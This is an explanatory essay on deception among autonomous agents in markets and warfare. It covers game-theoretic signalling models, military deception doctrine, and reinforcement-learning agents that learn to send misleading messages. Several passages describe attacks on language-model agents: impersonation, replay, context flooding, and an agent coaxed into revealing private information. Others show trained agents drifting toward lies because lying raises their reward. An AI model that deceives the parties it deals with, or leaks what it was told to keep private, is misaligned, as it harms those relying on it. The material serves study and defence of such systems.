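# Deceptive messages in markets and war: how autonomous agents should communicate and form beliefs

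## What makes a setting adversarial for an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. A setting is adversarial when a party that can send the agent messages gains if the agent acts on a false belief. For example, a seller may want a buyer to think that a rival has bid higher, or an army may want enemy drones to search the wrong valley. In this field, a message is anything sent or displayed that another agent may read as information, including a sentence, an order to buy shares, a radio call or the radar signature of a truck.

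*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reported that groups of advanced AI agents were still rare but already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to commanders in battle. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact directly or by changing a shared environment. An agent with private information can misreport it. An agent can also use the shared environment to mislead others without addressing them, for instance by placing a large order that every trader can see.

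An agent deceives another when it causes the other to hold a false belief, either on purpose or because doing so brought a reward. It can do this by lying, omission or misleading display. The definition includes reward because it is often unclear whether software has purposes. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, point out that agent-based systems might learn to deceive simply to optimise their objectives. An honest mistake is not deception, although it can harm the receiver just as much.

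### Language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents

A large language model is a neural network trained on large collections of text to interpret and produce language and computer code. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), an agent built on such a model can also observe its environment, plan several steps ahead and call outside tools. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes how the agent runs in a loop. At each step, a program gives the model the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, usually as a snippet of code. The program runs the code and returns the result as the next observation. When the model's output contains no more code, that output is the answer. An opponent's message therefore reaches the model as text in the same input as the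 owner's instructions, and the model can tell the two apart only by interpreting the text.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds, a training procedure adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to increase the total reward. If the agent can send signals, it learns which ones increase its reward, without needing to be told what they mean or whether they should be true. If a misleading signal brings more reward than an accurate one, the agent will learn to send it more often, even though no programmer told it to deceive.

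### The path of one message

Suppose a selling agent tells a buying agent that another customer has offered 90 for the goods. The seller sends the message and a channel carries it. The buyer identifies the sender, interprets the content, changes its belief about the competition and acts, perhaps by bidding 95. An adversary can exploit any of these steps.

The adversary may be the sender itself, which can simply lie. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) analyses agents negotiating in a toy world of blocks and shows that an agent can benefit from lying in some encounters. In *The case of the lying postman*, where the negotiating agents have letters to deliver, an agent can also benefit from hiding some of its letters. Other deceptions don't use statements at all. Order spoofing is when a trader places orders it intends to cancel,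 so that others misread supply or demand. Signal spoofing is when someone transmits a false navigation, identity or sensor signal that a machine accepts as real.

An outsider with access to the channel can alter, delay, block or read messages. *ACIArena* (2026), a test suite for attacks that spread between language-model agents, distinguishes tampering with messages in transit from planting malicious text in an agent's inputs and from corrupting the agent itself. Software agents also face an attack similar to radio jamming. In *Terrarium*'s (2025) experiments, attackers overfilled the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once, at a fraction of the cost of the agents' real task. An adversary can sometimes learn a secret without intercepting messages. *Terrarium* also reports that an agent explicitly instructed to keep others' private information to itself revealed it to a second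 agent whose job was to coax it out.

An adversary can also impersonate someone the receiver trusts, and with language-model agents this may take little skill. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that such systems often infer who is speaking from the conversation and from role descriptions, both of which an attacker can fake. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent that assigns work to others may treat a nearly identical name as equivalent to the genuine one, or even prefer it. The standard remedy is authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it. It does not prove that the message is true or, on its own, that it is not a copy of an old one. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes replay attacks, in which an adversary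 resubmits a genuine authorisation from an earlier exchange.

Authentication does not help once the adversary controls the genuine sender. The adversary may have captured a trusted agent, or it may have supplied an agent that was useful and harmless until the owner approved it. In the second case, the adversary abuses the approval later.

Even when the receiver knows exactly who is speaking, an adversary can exploit how the receiver interprets the message. A statement can be literally true and still suggest something false; the rival offer of 90, for example, may have been for a larger shipment. A language-model agent may also mistake information for an instruction. If a supplier's message tells the buying agent to raise its limit, the agent should treat this as information about what the supplier wants, but it may treat it as part of its task.

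Credulity is acting on claims without weighing the speaker's interests or checking the content. Its opposite, vigilance, is the ability to use good information from others and reject bad information by judging both the content and the speaker. Vigilance differs from blanket suspicion, because an agent that rejects everything also loses the warnings and offers it needs. Vigilance is easiest when a claim is verifiable, meaning that the receiver can check it, with some effort or expense, before or after acting on it. For example, a buyer who is told of a rival bid might ask to see it.

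Military planners work through nearly the same chain from the deceiver's end. In *JP 3-13.4*, their doctrine on military deception, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ask whether the target will see a planned deception, whether the target will conclude that the observation is valid, and what the target will then do or refrain from doing. They call the channels to the decision maker conduits. A simple conduit delivers the data directly. A complex one contains filters, such as an analyst or a headquarters, that may change the content, add context or delay it, so a deceiver has to plan for the version that reaches the decision maker. The Department of the Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines the objective of a deception by what the enemy does, such as keeping an armoured reserve where it cannot interfere with an attack until 36 hours after the start. The false belief is only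 a means to that end, so the deception has failed if the enemy believes the story but moves the reserve anyway.

### Opposed interests, shared interests and captured allies

How much an agent should worry about deception depends on what the other side wants. Zlotkin and Rosenschein sort encounters into three types. In a conflict, the agents cannot both reach their goals. In a compromise, they can, though each would have done better alone. In a cooperative encounter, each does better with the other than alone. Where interests are fully opposed, as between a missile and the ship it is chasing, one side's gain is the other's loss. A signal that changes the missile's course in a way that helps the ship therefore hurts the missile, so a well-designed missile has no reason to act on anything the ship volunteers.

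Most bargaining mixes shared and opposed interests. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 60 and a buyer would pay as much as 100. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst terms at which each would still deal. Any price between them leaves both better off, so both want to find out that a deal is possible. But their interests conflict over how to divide the 40 between the limits, and each gains if the other misjudges its limit. If the seller insists that it cannot go below 85 and the buyer insists that it cannot go above 70, they may miss a deal that would have benefited both, even though each lie seemed sensible on its own. Partly shared interests leave some room for honest communication, even through cheap talk (messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked). Where cheap talk fails, information can still be carried by a costly signal, which is believable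 because a deceiver would lose more by sending it than an honest sender would.

An agent that knows an opponent's interests can discount the opponent's messages, but it has good reason to believe a teammate, which makes a captured teammate valuable to the enemy. The worst case is usually called a Byzantine member, a teammate that is faulty or captured and may send any message, including different messages to different teammates. Schroeder de Witt argues that constant suspicion of teammates would protect agents from betrayal but leave them unable to work together, because it would destroy the trust that cooperation requires.

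### Markets and battlefields

Markets and battlefields are the settings where agents most clearly face people who gain from misleading them. The two differ in five ways that determine which kinds of defence against deception are available.

| | Markets | Battlefields |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Both parties to a trade normally expect to benefit and fight over the division | Few, chiefly limits that both sides want to keep, such as a ceasefire or an exchange of prisoners |
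| Repeated dealings | Common, so a liar risks later business | Common, but neither side expects the other to be honest next time |
| Known identity | Known to the parties in most contracts; often hidden on public exchanges | Allies use codes and procedures; enemies hide or imitate |
| Outside enforcement | Courts, regulators and exchanges can fine, exclude or cancel | Nobody can step in during the fighting; punishment comes late, if at all |
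| Cost of one error | Mostly money, and sometimes reversible | Lives, and irreversible |

The columns describe typical cases. An anonymous trader on a fast exchange, who will never knowingly meet the same counterparty again, is closer to the battlefield column than a wholesaler with regular customers is. The last row needs the most care, because market errors can compound. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. As Schroeder de Witt recounts, later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The military counterpart is a "flash war", which has not happened. Automated systems shorten decisions to fractions of a second and make it harder to tell who did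 what, so a conflict could grow before anyone had checked the report that began it. A mistaken strike also cannot be undone in the way that an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

### Measuring the damage

Computer scientists were holding workshops on the subject by 1998, when Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi, in *The challenge of trust*, reported on a meeting about deception, fraud and trust in agent societies. Working simulations of deceptive software agents date from the early 2000s. *Towards deception in agents* (2003) presented a test-bed whose agents ranged from benevolent to selfish and differed in trustworthiness. From about the same time comes a simple measure of what a false message costs. Ward and Hexmoor, in *Deception as a Means for Power among Collaborative Agents*, take the value of the plan the receiver had before the message and subtract the true value of the plan it adopts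 after believing it:

damage = value of the plan without the message − true value of the plan after believing it

In their example, an agent has a plan worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A message about the terrain persuades it to switch to a plan that seems to be worth 0.7. The information is out of date and the new plan is actually worth 0.3, so the damage is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A helpful message would have negative damage. The measure counts the harm even though nobody lied. This is a strength, because the receiver suffers the same either way, but it also means the measure cannot identify a deceiver by itself. The 0.5 appears to be the agent's own estimate under its old beliefs. If those beliefs were also wrong, the measure attributes harm to the message that would have happened without it.

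Ward and Hexmoor applied the measure to five simulated agents that competed for squares of land and sent each other reports about the terrain. When two agents deceived often and three were honest, the deceivers did well, and their messages scored about 139% higher on the measure than the honest agents' messages. When all five deceived, the average damage was the highest of any run and the agents gained the least land. The deceivers' success also depended on knowing how their victims planned, because they chose each lie by simulating the victim's reaction. Without that knowledge, the damage they did fell by about two thirds or three quarters, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The honest agents then gained 28% more land than in a comparable run with no deceivers, because the deceivers still sent some truthful reports and most of their lies failed. The simulation is small and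 its rules are invented, but it suggests that an agent can benefit from keeping its way of planning private and can lose out by ignoring a known liar altogether.

### What to send and what to believe

The designer of such an agent faces two questions, the first of which is what the agent should send. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, split this question into what to communicate, to whom and how, and propose that a rational speaker choose whatever benefits it most in the interaction. That rule doesn't mention truth, so truth affects the choice only through the consequences: how much a lie harms the agent once someone discovers it, what an eavesdropper learns from an honest report, and what the law or the agent's owner forbids.

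The agent must also decide how far to believe what it hears. With Ward and Hexmoor's numbers, keeping the old plan is worth 0.5, while switching is worth 0.7 if the message is true and 0.3 if it is false, so switching is better only when the chance that the message is true exceeds 50%. If a false message would leave the agent with nothing, that chance has to exceed about 71%. The agent must estimate the chance, and in an adversarial setting the sender may be trying to raise the estimate.

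## When an opponent's message carries information

An agent can estimate how often a faulty sensor is wrong from the sensor's past errors. It cannot treat an opponent's messages the same way, because the opponent picks each message for its effect and will pick differently once the agent changes how it reacts. Davis (2016), in *Deception in Game Theory*, a thesis written at the US Air Force's graduate school, says the main difference between deception and ordinary uncertainty is that someone designs the deception. Gathering more information normally reduces uncertainty, but it can make deception more damaging when the opponent controls what information is available.

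Game theory solves for the sender's and receiver's behavior together. In an equilibrium, the sender has a rule for what to send in each situation, the receiver has a rule for what to do after each message, and neither would gain by changing its own rule alone. The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, weighing how often a sender in each possible situation would send the message it received. A message carries information if it changes those beliefs, whatever its literal meaning.

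Cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose its words with care, and if the words are arbitrary, the receiver is right to ignore them. The theory can therefore show when messages could carry information, but not that they will.

### A sender with a known bias

The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a supplier's agent knows how much stock a shop will sell, a number t between 0 (nothing) and 1 (a full truck), with every value equally likely. The shop's agent doesn't know t and must choose an order, a. The shop wants the order to equal t. The supplier wants it to equal t + b, where b is the supplier's bias, and both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the order and what it wanted:

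shop's loss = (a − t)²

supplier's loss = (a − t − b)²

Exact honesty cannot last, because the supplier would exaggerate if the shop believed precise figures. If b is 0.1, for example, a supplier that expected sales of 0.5 would report 0.6. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender (here, the supplier) in effect reports only which of several intervals t lies in.

The case of two messages, "low" and "high", takes a few lines to work out. Suppose the supplier says "low" when t is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The shop's best order is then the middle of the interval it has heard about, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". A supplier with t exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two orders, since otherwise suppliers just to one side of c would switch messages. Its ideal order, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

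c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

c = ½ − 2b

At b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the shop orders 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A supplier with t = 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from either order. "Low" is precise, and the shop can believe it because a supplier with strong sales ahead would not want an order of 0.15. "High" is vaguer because it covers 70% of the range. As b grows, the "low" interval shrinks, and it disappears at b = ¼. For b of ¼ or more, every supplier would say "high", so the shop learns nothing.

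With a smaller bias, more than two messages are possible. Wolitzky's (2024) notes for a graduate course at MIT, *Lecture 4*, give the equation that links successive cutoffs, which implies that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals fit at b = 0.05, with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47, but not at b = 0.1, where the second and third would have to be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long.

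Even two words reduce the shop's average loss at b = 0.1 from 0.083, its loss with no information, to 0.031. The supplier's average loss is always b² more than the shop's, so it falls by the same amount. If the supplier could bind itself to tell the exact truth, its average loss would fall further, from 0.041 to 0.010. The temptation to exaggerate hurts the supplier too, because a shop that expects exaggeration will discount what it hears.

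There is also some reason to expect the informative equilibrium rather than babbling. Wolitzky describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. An equilibrium fails the test if a supplier with t = 0 would gain by proving that t is 0. This supplier wants an order of 0.1, and proof would bring an order of 0. If the shop ignores all messages and orders 0.5, the supplier would gain from proof, so babbling fails. In the informative equilibrium, the shop responds to "low" with an order of 0.15, which the supplier prefers to 0. Only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test in this model.

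The result has held up well. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, people passed on less information as their interests diverged, and average payoffs came close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But the senders' messages consistently revealed more than the theory predicts, so a human receiver who applied the theory strictly would have ignored some useful information.

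The model has one unknown number and one decision, but cheap talk can convey more when there is more to talk about. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from being told to buy something. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. If it names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is also better off. This depends on the seller not caring which good it sells. If it privately earns slightly more on one, it will probably recommend that one.

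Aybas and Callander (2023), in *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study an expert who advises a receiver on a choice among many actions whose effects are largely unknown. They find an equilibrium in which the receiver does exactly what the expert would have done with full authority. In the simple model, the shop can correct for the supplier's bias because it knows which way to adjust the order, but a receiver that cannot tell how to adjust a recommendation may do best to follow it despite the bias.

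### When interests are fully opposed

If one side's gain is always the other's loss, cheap talk doesn't change what either side earns on average. Let v be what the receiver would earn on average without messages. The receiver can ignore the sender, so in equilibrium it earns at least v. The sender can pick messages at random, regardless of what it knows. The receiver's reactions would then be unrelated to the facts, and the receiver would earn at most v. In equilibrium the sender does at least as well as it would by picking at random, so the receiver earns exactly v.

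The argument holds only when one side's gain equals the other's loss. Wolitzky notes that it fails when the two sides merely rank the outcomes in opposite order. Cheap talk can be just as uninformative between parties whose interests are not opposed, if the sender wants the same reaction in every situation. The seller who claims that a rival has offered 90 wants a higher bid whether or not the rival exists, so if the claim raised bids, every seller would make it.

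In equilibrium, nobody falls for a costless lie told by an enemy, yet armies tell such lies and sometimes succeed. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies ran Operation Fortitude to make Germany expect the attack at Calais. Hendricks and McAfee offer one explanation, a model in which the attacker bears the cost of placing some force at the wrong site and the defender sees an unreliable indication of where the force is. Fully rational players then deceive each other with some success. Crawford (2001) objects in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* that faking an army costs little compared with moving one. He adds that the model treats the two sites as interchangeable, so it cannot explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy instead of the reverse.

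Crawford's own explanation is that some players reason imperfectly. In his game, the attacker announces a target and then attacks either Calais or Normandy, while the defender guards one of them. The announcement itself doesn't change the payoffs. The attacker gains 1 from attacking an unguarded Normandy and more, say 1.4, from attacking an unguarded Calais, because Calais is easier to attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If everyone is fully rational, the announcement conveys no information and the attacker can expect to gain about 0.58.

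Now suppose that some attackers always tell the truth and others always lie, and that both kinds go for Calais because it is worth more. Some defenders believe what they hear and others assume the opposite. The remaining players on each side are sophisticated, meaning that they know this mix and respond to it as well as possible. Let the attackers be 60% liars, 20% truth-tellers and 20% sophisticated, and the defenders 45% believers, 15% inverters and 40% sophisticated. Crawford's conditions then give the following result:

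- A sophisticated attacker announces Calais and attacks Normandy. This succeeds against the believers and the sophisticated defenders, so it is worth 0.85. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would succeed only against the believers and be worth 0.63.
- A sophisticated defender who hears "Calais" faces a truth-teller or a sophisticated attacker with equal probability. Guarding Calais costs it 0.5 on average and guarding Normandy costs it 0.7. It guards Calais, although it knows that half of these announcements are feints.

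The sophisticated defender accepts the smaller loss to avoid the larger one, so it is not exactly fooled. If liars still outnumber truth-tellers three to one and believers still outnumber inverters three to one, the feint remains the equilibrium as long as believers make up less than about 58% of defenders and sophisticated attackers less than about 26% of attackers. With more believers than that, the sophisticated attacker does better by announcing Normandy and attacking the more valuable target. When most players on both sides are sophisticated, the advantage disappears and every type earns what it would have earned if everyone were rational.

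Lafky, Lai and Lim credit Crawford's 2003 model as the first to apply "level-k" reasoning to communication. In level-k reasoning, each player assumes that the others think fewer steps ahead than it does. The model implies that the value of a lie depends on how many receivers are credulous, and that their credulity can harm an agent that isn't credulous itself.

### Bluffing about strength

In many conflicts the message is an action. Ward and colleagues use a small war game to define deception. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. It either retreats or defends. An attacker sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 2 if the attacker leaves it alone, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

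In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues analyse, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only those who retreat. A weak defender that bluffs by defending scores 2. If it retreated, the attacker would see that it was weak and attack, and it would score 1. The attacker can't gain by changing its strategy either, because nine out of ten defenders are strong. The bluff always works because so few defenders are bluffing.

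Ward and colleagues count this as deception if the defender acts in order to influence the attacker's decision, the attacker holds a false belief, and the defender doesn't share that belief. They define belief by behaviour. The attacker believes the defender is strong if it acts as it would knowing that the defender was strong, and would have acted differently knowing that the defender was not.

Now lower the chance of strength to 0.3 and keep the payoffs. If every weak defender bluffed, 70% of those standing their ground would be weak and the attacker would attack them all, so bluffing would fail. If no weak defender bluffed, the attacker would leave every standing defender alone, so bluffing would pay. The only stable outcome lies in between, with each side acting unpredictably. Let q be the share of weak defenders that bluff. The attacker is willing to go either way only if a standing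 defender is equally likely to be strong or weak:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q) = 0.5, so q = 3/7

Let p be the chance that the attacker attacks a standing defender. A weak defender scores 2(1 − p) on average if it bluffs and 1 if it retreats, so it is willing to do either only if:

2(1 − p) = 1, so p = ½

The weak side therefore bluffs about 43% of the time, and the attacker attacks half of those who defend. Seeing a defence raises the attacker's belief in strength from 0.3 to 0.5, so the message does carry information. Yet the attacker gains nothing from it, because its average score is 0.7, the same as if it ignored the message and attacked everyone. The strong defender does benefit, scoring 2 instead of the 1 it would score if the attacker ignored the message. The definition of belief fits this case poorly because it is all or nothing, and an attacker at even odds is neither convinced nor unconvinced.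 Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

### Signals that cost a liar more

In this game, a weak defender that stands and fights already gives up the 1 it would have scored by retreating. It may still bluff because it can win 2 by doing so. Suppose instead that retreating is worth k to a weak defender. If k is above 2, weak defenders always retreat, so the attacker can be sure that any defender that stands and fights is strong.

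A penalty below that level changes how often the attacker attacks but not how often the weak bluff. The bluffing rate of 3/7 depends on the attacker's payoffs and not on k, while the attack rate becomes 1 − k/2. Raising k from 1 to 1.8 therefore lowers the share of those who defend that the attacker attacks from 50% to 10%, while the weak bluff as often as before. So a modest penalty for lying can make receivers more trusting even though senders are no more honest.

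Economists associate costly signals with Michael Spence, whose best-known case is education. As Sobel (2013), in *Giving and Receiving Advice*, puts it, workers may pay for education that does nothing for their productivity in order to convince an employer. Suppose an able worker would earn 40 more than a less able one if employers could tell them apart. A course that teaches nothing costs an able worker 20 in effort and a less able one 50. Only the able take it, so the certificate is believable. The general condition is:

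cost to an honest sender < gain from being believed < cost to a deceiver

The difference between the two costs matters more than their size. If a course cost everyone 30, everyone would take it and completing it would prove nothing. If it cost everyone 50, nobody would take it. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) lists two requirements for this kind of signalling: the message itself affects the sender's payoff, and its cost changes with the sender's type in a consistent direction. Such signalling is wasteful because the able worker spends 20 to prove something that was already true. A warrant, a deposit that a seller loses if its claim proves false, avoids most of this waste because only liars expect to pay.

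Sometimes lying gets harder as the lie gets bigger, as when a larger fake takes more work. If there is no upper limit to what a sender can claim, there is an equilibrium in which every sender exaggerates and the receiver works out the truth by subtracting the exaggeration. If there is a limit, this equilibrium fails because senders near the top run out of room to exaggerate and the receiver cannot tell them apart.

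### Evidence, and what silence means

Another remedy is to let the sender prove its claims. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the study of senders who can withhold information but cannot lie began with two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. The main result is that withholding doesn't help these senders.

Suppose a seller has a certificate that shows the quality of its goods, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer pays what it expects the goods to be worth. If silent sellers received the average price of 50, every seller with a quality above 50 would show its certificate. The buyer would then realise that a silent seller has a quality between 0 and 50, and would pay 25. Sellers above 25 would then show their certificates too, which would lower the price for silent sellers to 12.5, and so on until only the seller with the lowest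 quality had nothing to gain by showing its certificate. The buyer is therefore right to assume that a silent seller's goods are of the lowest possible quality.

The argument depends on several conditions, and it weakens when any of them fails:

- The buyer must know that the seller has the evidence. If half of all sellers have no certificate, a silent seller might be one of them. The price for silence then settles at about 41, and sellers whose certificates show less than 41 hide them among the honest sellers who have none.
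- Showing the evidence must be free. If it costs 10, sellers with a quality below 20 stay silent, because the price for silence is 10 and a certificate would raise what they keep by less than nothing.
- The receiver must know what the sender wants it to think. An army that refuses to reveal its numbers may be hiding weakness, or it may be strong and hoping for an attack. Silence cannot be bad news if the receiver doesn't know which news is bad.
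- The evidence must not help anyone else. A seller may keep a genuine rival offer private because the rival demanded it, and a unit that proves its strength may also reveal its position.
- The receiver must draw the inference at all. A buyer that treats a missing certificate as no information will keep paying 50 for goods that are worth much less.

These exceptions apply to many of the situations agents face, especially in war. The surer an agent is that the sender had the proof and could have shown it with little effort or risk, the more it should treat silence as bad news.

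### Committing to a reporting rule in advance

A sender can also gain credibility by fixing its reporting rule before it learns the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call this Bayesian persuasion. Frechette (2017) compares it with other models by whether they include verification and commitment. Cheap talk has neither, disclosure has only verification, and Bayesian persuasion has only commitment.

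An example from Wolitzky can be applied to a broker selling two funds. A client is equally likely to be suited to fund 1 or fund 2. It gains 1/3 from buying the right fund and loses 1 from buying the wrong one, so it buys only if it is at least 75% sure. The broker knows which fund is suitable, but earns 2 from selling fund 2 and only 1 from selling fund 1.

Suppose the broker commits to recommending fund 2 whenever it is suitable, and also in one third of the cases where fund 1 is suitable. A client that hears "fund 2" is then exactly 75% sure that fund 2 is suitable, and buys it. The broker sells fund 2 two thirds of the time and fund 1 the rest, and earns 5/3 on average. Without the commitment, if the client followed the broker's advice, the broker would recommend fund 2 every time, and the client would stop listening. The broker can then earn at most 1, in an equilibrium where the client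 turns down half of all recommendations of fund 2.

Commitment makes the broker believable, but the broker still mixes in as many misleading recommendations as the client will tolerate. The same is true in the war game when the defender has a 0.3 chance of being strong. If the defender could commit to bluffing just under 3/7 of the time when weak, it would escape attack whenever it defended, and its average score would rise from 1.3 to nearly 1.9. The attacker would still score about 0.7.

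The difficulty is proving that the commitment binds. Frechette describes an experiment that varies how strongly the sender is committed. The sender chooses a reporting rule that the receiver sees, then learns the facts and may secretly revise its choice. The message follows the original rule with probability ρ and the revised choice otherwise, so ρ ranges from 0 (cheap talk) to 1 (full commitment). A software agent with published reporting code falls somewhere in between if its operator can replace the code without telling anyone.

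### Two informants who want opposite things

Wolitzky shows that a receiver can learn the truth by hearing both sides, even with cheap talk, if there is some action that both senders dislike. The receiver threatens to take that action whenever their reports disagree, and each sender then tells the truth because it expects the other to. No such action exists when there are only two options and each sender backs a different one, because whatever hurts one sender benefits the other.

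Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, studies this harder case and assumes that bigger lies reduce a sender's payoff more. In his example, the truth is a number that is positive if the receiver should accept a proposal and negative if it should refuse. One sender always wants the receiver to accept, and the other always wants it to refuse. Each sender gains 1 by getting its way and loses an amount equal to the distance between its report and the truth. The receiver accepts if the average of the two reports is zero or more.

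If the truth is above ½, the opponent of the proposal would have to report a number below −½ to win. That lie would subtract more than 1 from its payoff, so it tells the truth, and the supporter has no need to exaggerate. If the truth is ¼, the opponent can win by reporting a number just below −¼, which subtracts only ½, unless the supporter has exaggerated too. To avoid being predictable, each side tells the truth half the time and otherwise picks a number at random, with all values in its range equally likely. The supporter picks between ¼ and ¾, and the opponent between −¾ and −¼.

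From these figures, the receiver chooses wrongly in 3/8 of such cases. By the same reasoning, it errs 18% of the time when the truth is 0.4 and 48% of the time when the truth is 0.1. Two opposed informants therefore settle clear cases but help little in close ones. When both reports point the same way, the receiver can rely on that direction. When they conflict, it knows that at least one is false and sides with the more extreme report.

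Vaccari notes that the receiver would learn nothing from these senders if they could lie without penalty, and everything if they couldn't lie at all. Other equilibria of his model do reveal the right choice every time, but they require the receiver to hold a strange belief. If both senders unexpectedly report the same positive number, the receiver must suspect that the truth is negative and that one of them lied against its own interest. These equilibria disappear if there is a small chance that the receiver misreads a report. Vaccari also finds that increasing the penalty for one sender's lies leads the other to reveal more, so a receiver that can penalise only one side still gets some benefit from both.

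### Where real agents depart from the theory

All these results assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants. A receiver that is wrong about the sender's bias can do worse than one that ignores the message. In the stock example, suppose the shop assumes a bias of 0.1 when the supplier's bias is really 0.4. The supplier says "high" every time, the shop orders 0.65 every time, and its average loss is 0.106, compared with 0.083 if it had ignored the supplier.

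The theory also assumes that both sides have found the equilibrium. People often haven't, as the laboratory senders who revealed too much show, and language models depart from it too. Learning agents have a more basic problem, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes. A learner faces a fixed problem only while the other agents stay the same, and they don't when all of them are learning at once. The paper also cites theorems showing that agents who adjust without reference to each other's payoffs are not, in general, guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Two learning agents in the war game therefore may not settle at 3/7 and ½. A defender might bluff more and more until the attacker learns to attack everyone, then stop bluffing until the attacker learns to hold back, and start again.

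Davis surveyed game models of deception and found that few included the cost of a deception and none included the risk that an opponent aware of it would exploit it.

Most of the models above describe a single encounter, but agents often hear from the same sender many times. A record of accurate messages is some evidence of honesty, but an enemy can build one on purpose. Crawford mentions a 1985 analysis by Sobel in which an enemy sender builds a reputation as a friend and eventually exploits it. If an agent sets its trust by counting past accurate messages, without regard to how much was at stake each time, such an enemy can earn that trust by telling the truth about minor matters and then lie about an important one.

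## How agents learn to mislead

The senders in the previous section's models work out which message serves them best, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning can come to send the same message without that reasoning. Suppose a selling agent has a reservation price of 60 and can tell a buyer either that it won't go below 60 or that it won't go below 80. Buyers who hear the first message pay 75 on average, and buyers who hear the second pay 85. If the agent starts by sending each message half the time, it earns 15 after the truth, 25 after the lie and 20 on average. A common training rule makes a message more likely if it earned more than the average and less likely if it earned less. Each round of training therefore makes the lie a little more frequent, until the agent hardly ever tells the truth.

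The same rule can also favour honesty, depending on who receives the message and what they can do in response. If half the buyers who hear "80" walk away, the lie earns only 12.50 on average and training moves the agent towards the truth. If buyers ignore both messages, the two earn the same and training does not move the agent towards either.

### Selfish negotiators with nothing to say

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of agents divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent had its own private value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The agents took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached the limit of 4 to 10 turns without agreeing, both got nothing.

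The researchers varied how the agents could communicate. One channel showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. A second channel carried cheap talk, in strings of symbols that meant nothing at the start. The researchers also varied the reward. A selfish agent received the value of its own items, while a prosocial agent received the sum of both agents' values.

With cheap talk alone, selfish pairs reached 75% of the highest joint value available. They reached 77% with no communication, so cheap talk did not help them. When they had cheap talk and could also see each other's binding proposals, they reached 87%. Prosocial pairs reached 99% with cheap talk and 95% without it.

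The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were, and proposed taking everything, but they did not learn to lie. To test what information the messages carried, Cao and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' private values from them. It correctly predicted 81% of the second agent's values for prosocial pairs but only 25% for selfish pairs, compared with 20% by chance.

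A lie works only if the receiver already takes messages to mean something. These symbols started without meaning, and the selfish agents never gave them any, which is the babbling outcome that game theory allows for. Cao and colleagues suspect that the one-off games contributed, because an agent that can't remember earlier games can't punish a partner for misleading it. The experiment doesn't rule out that selfish agents could have learned a useful code with a different training method.

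Selfish agents could also do well without deceiving anyone. In another experiment, a selfish agent negotiated with a community of ten agents, half of them prosocial. In negotiations with the prosocial agents, it got 82% of everything it valued when it could see only proposals and couldn't tell its partners apart, and practically all of it when each partner had a name tag.

### One selfish agent in a trusting team

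In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team of agents to maximise the team's total reward. The agents moved around a simulated grid, saw only their own surroundings and exchanged lists of numbers with agents nearby. After the team had learned to communicate, the researchers replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own results. They trained only the new agent at first, then let the others resume training.

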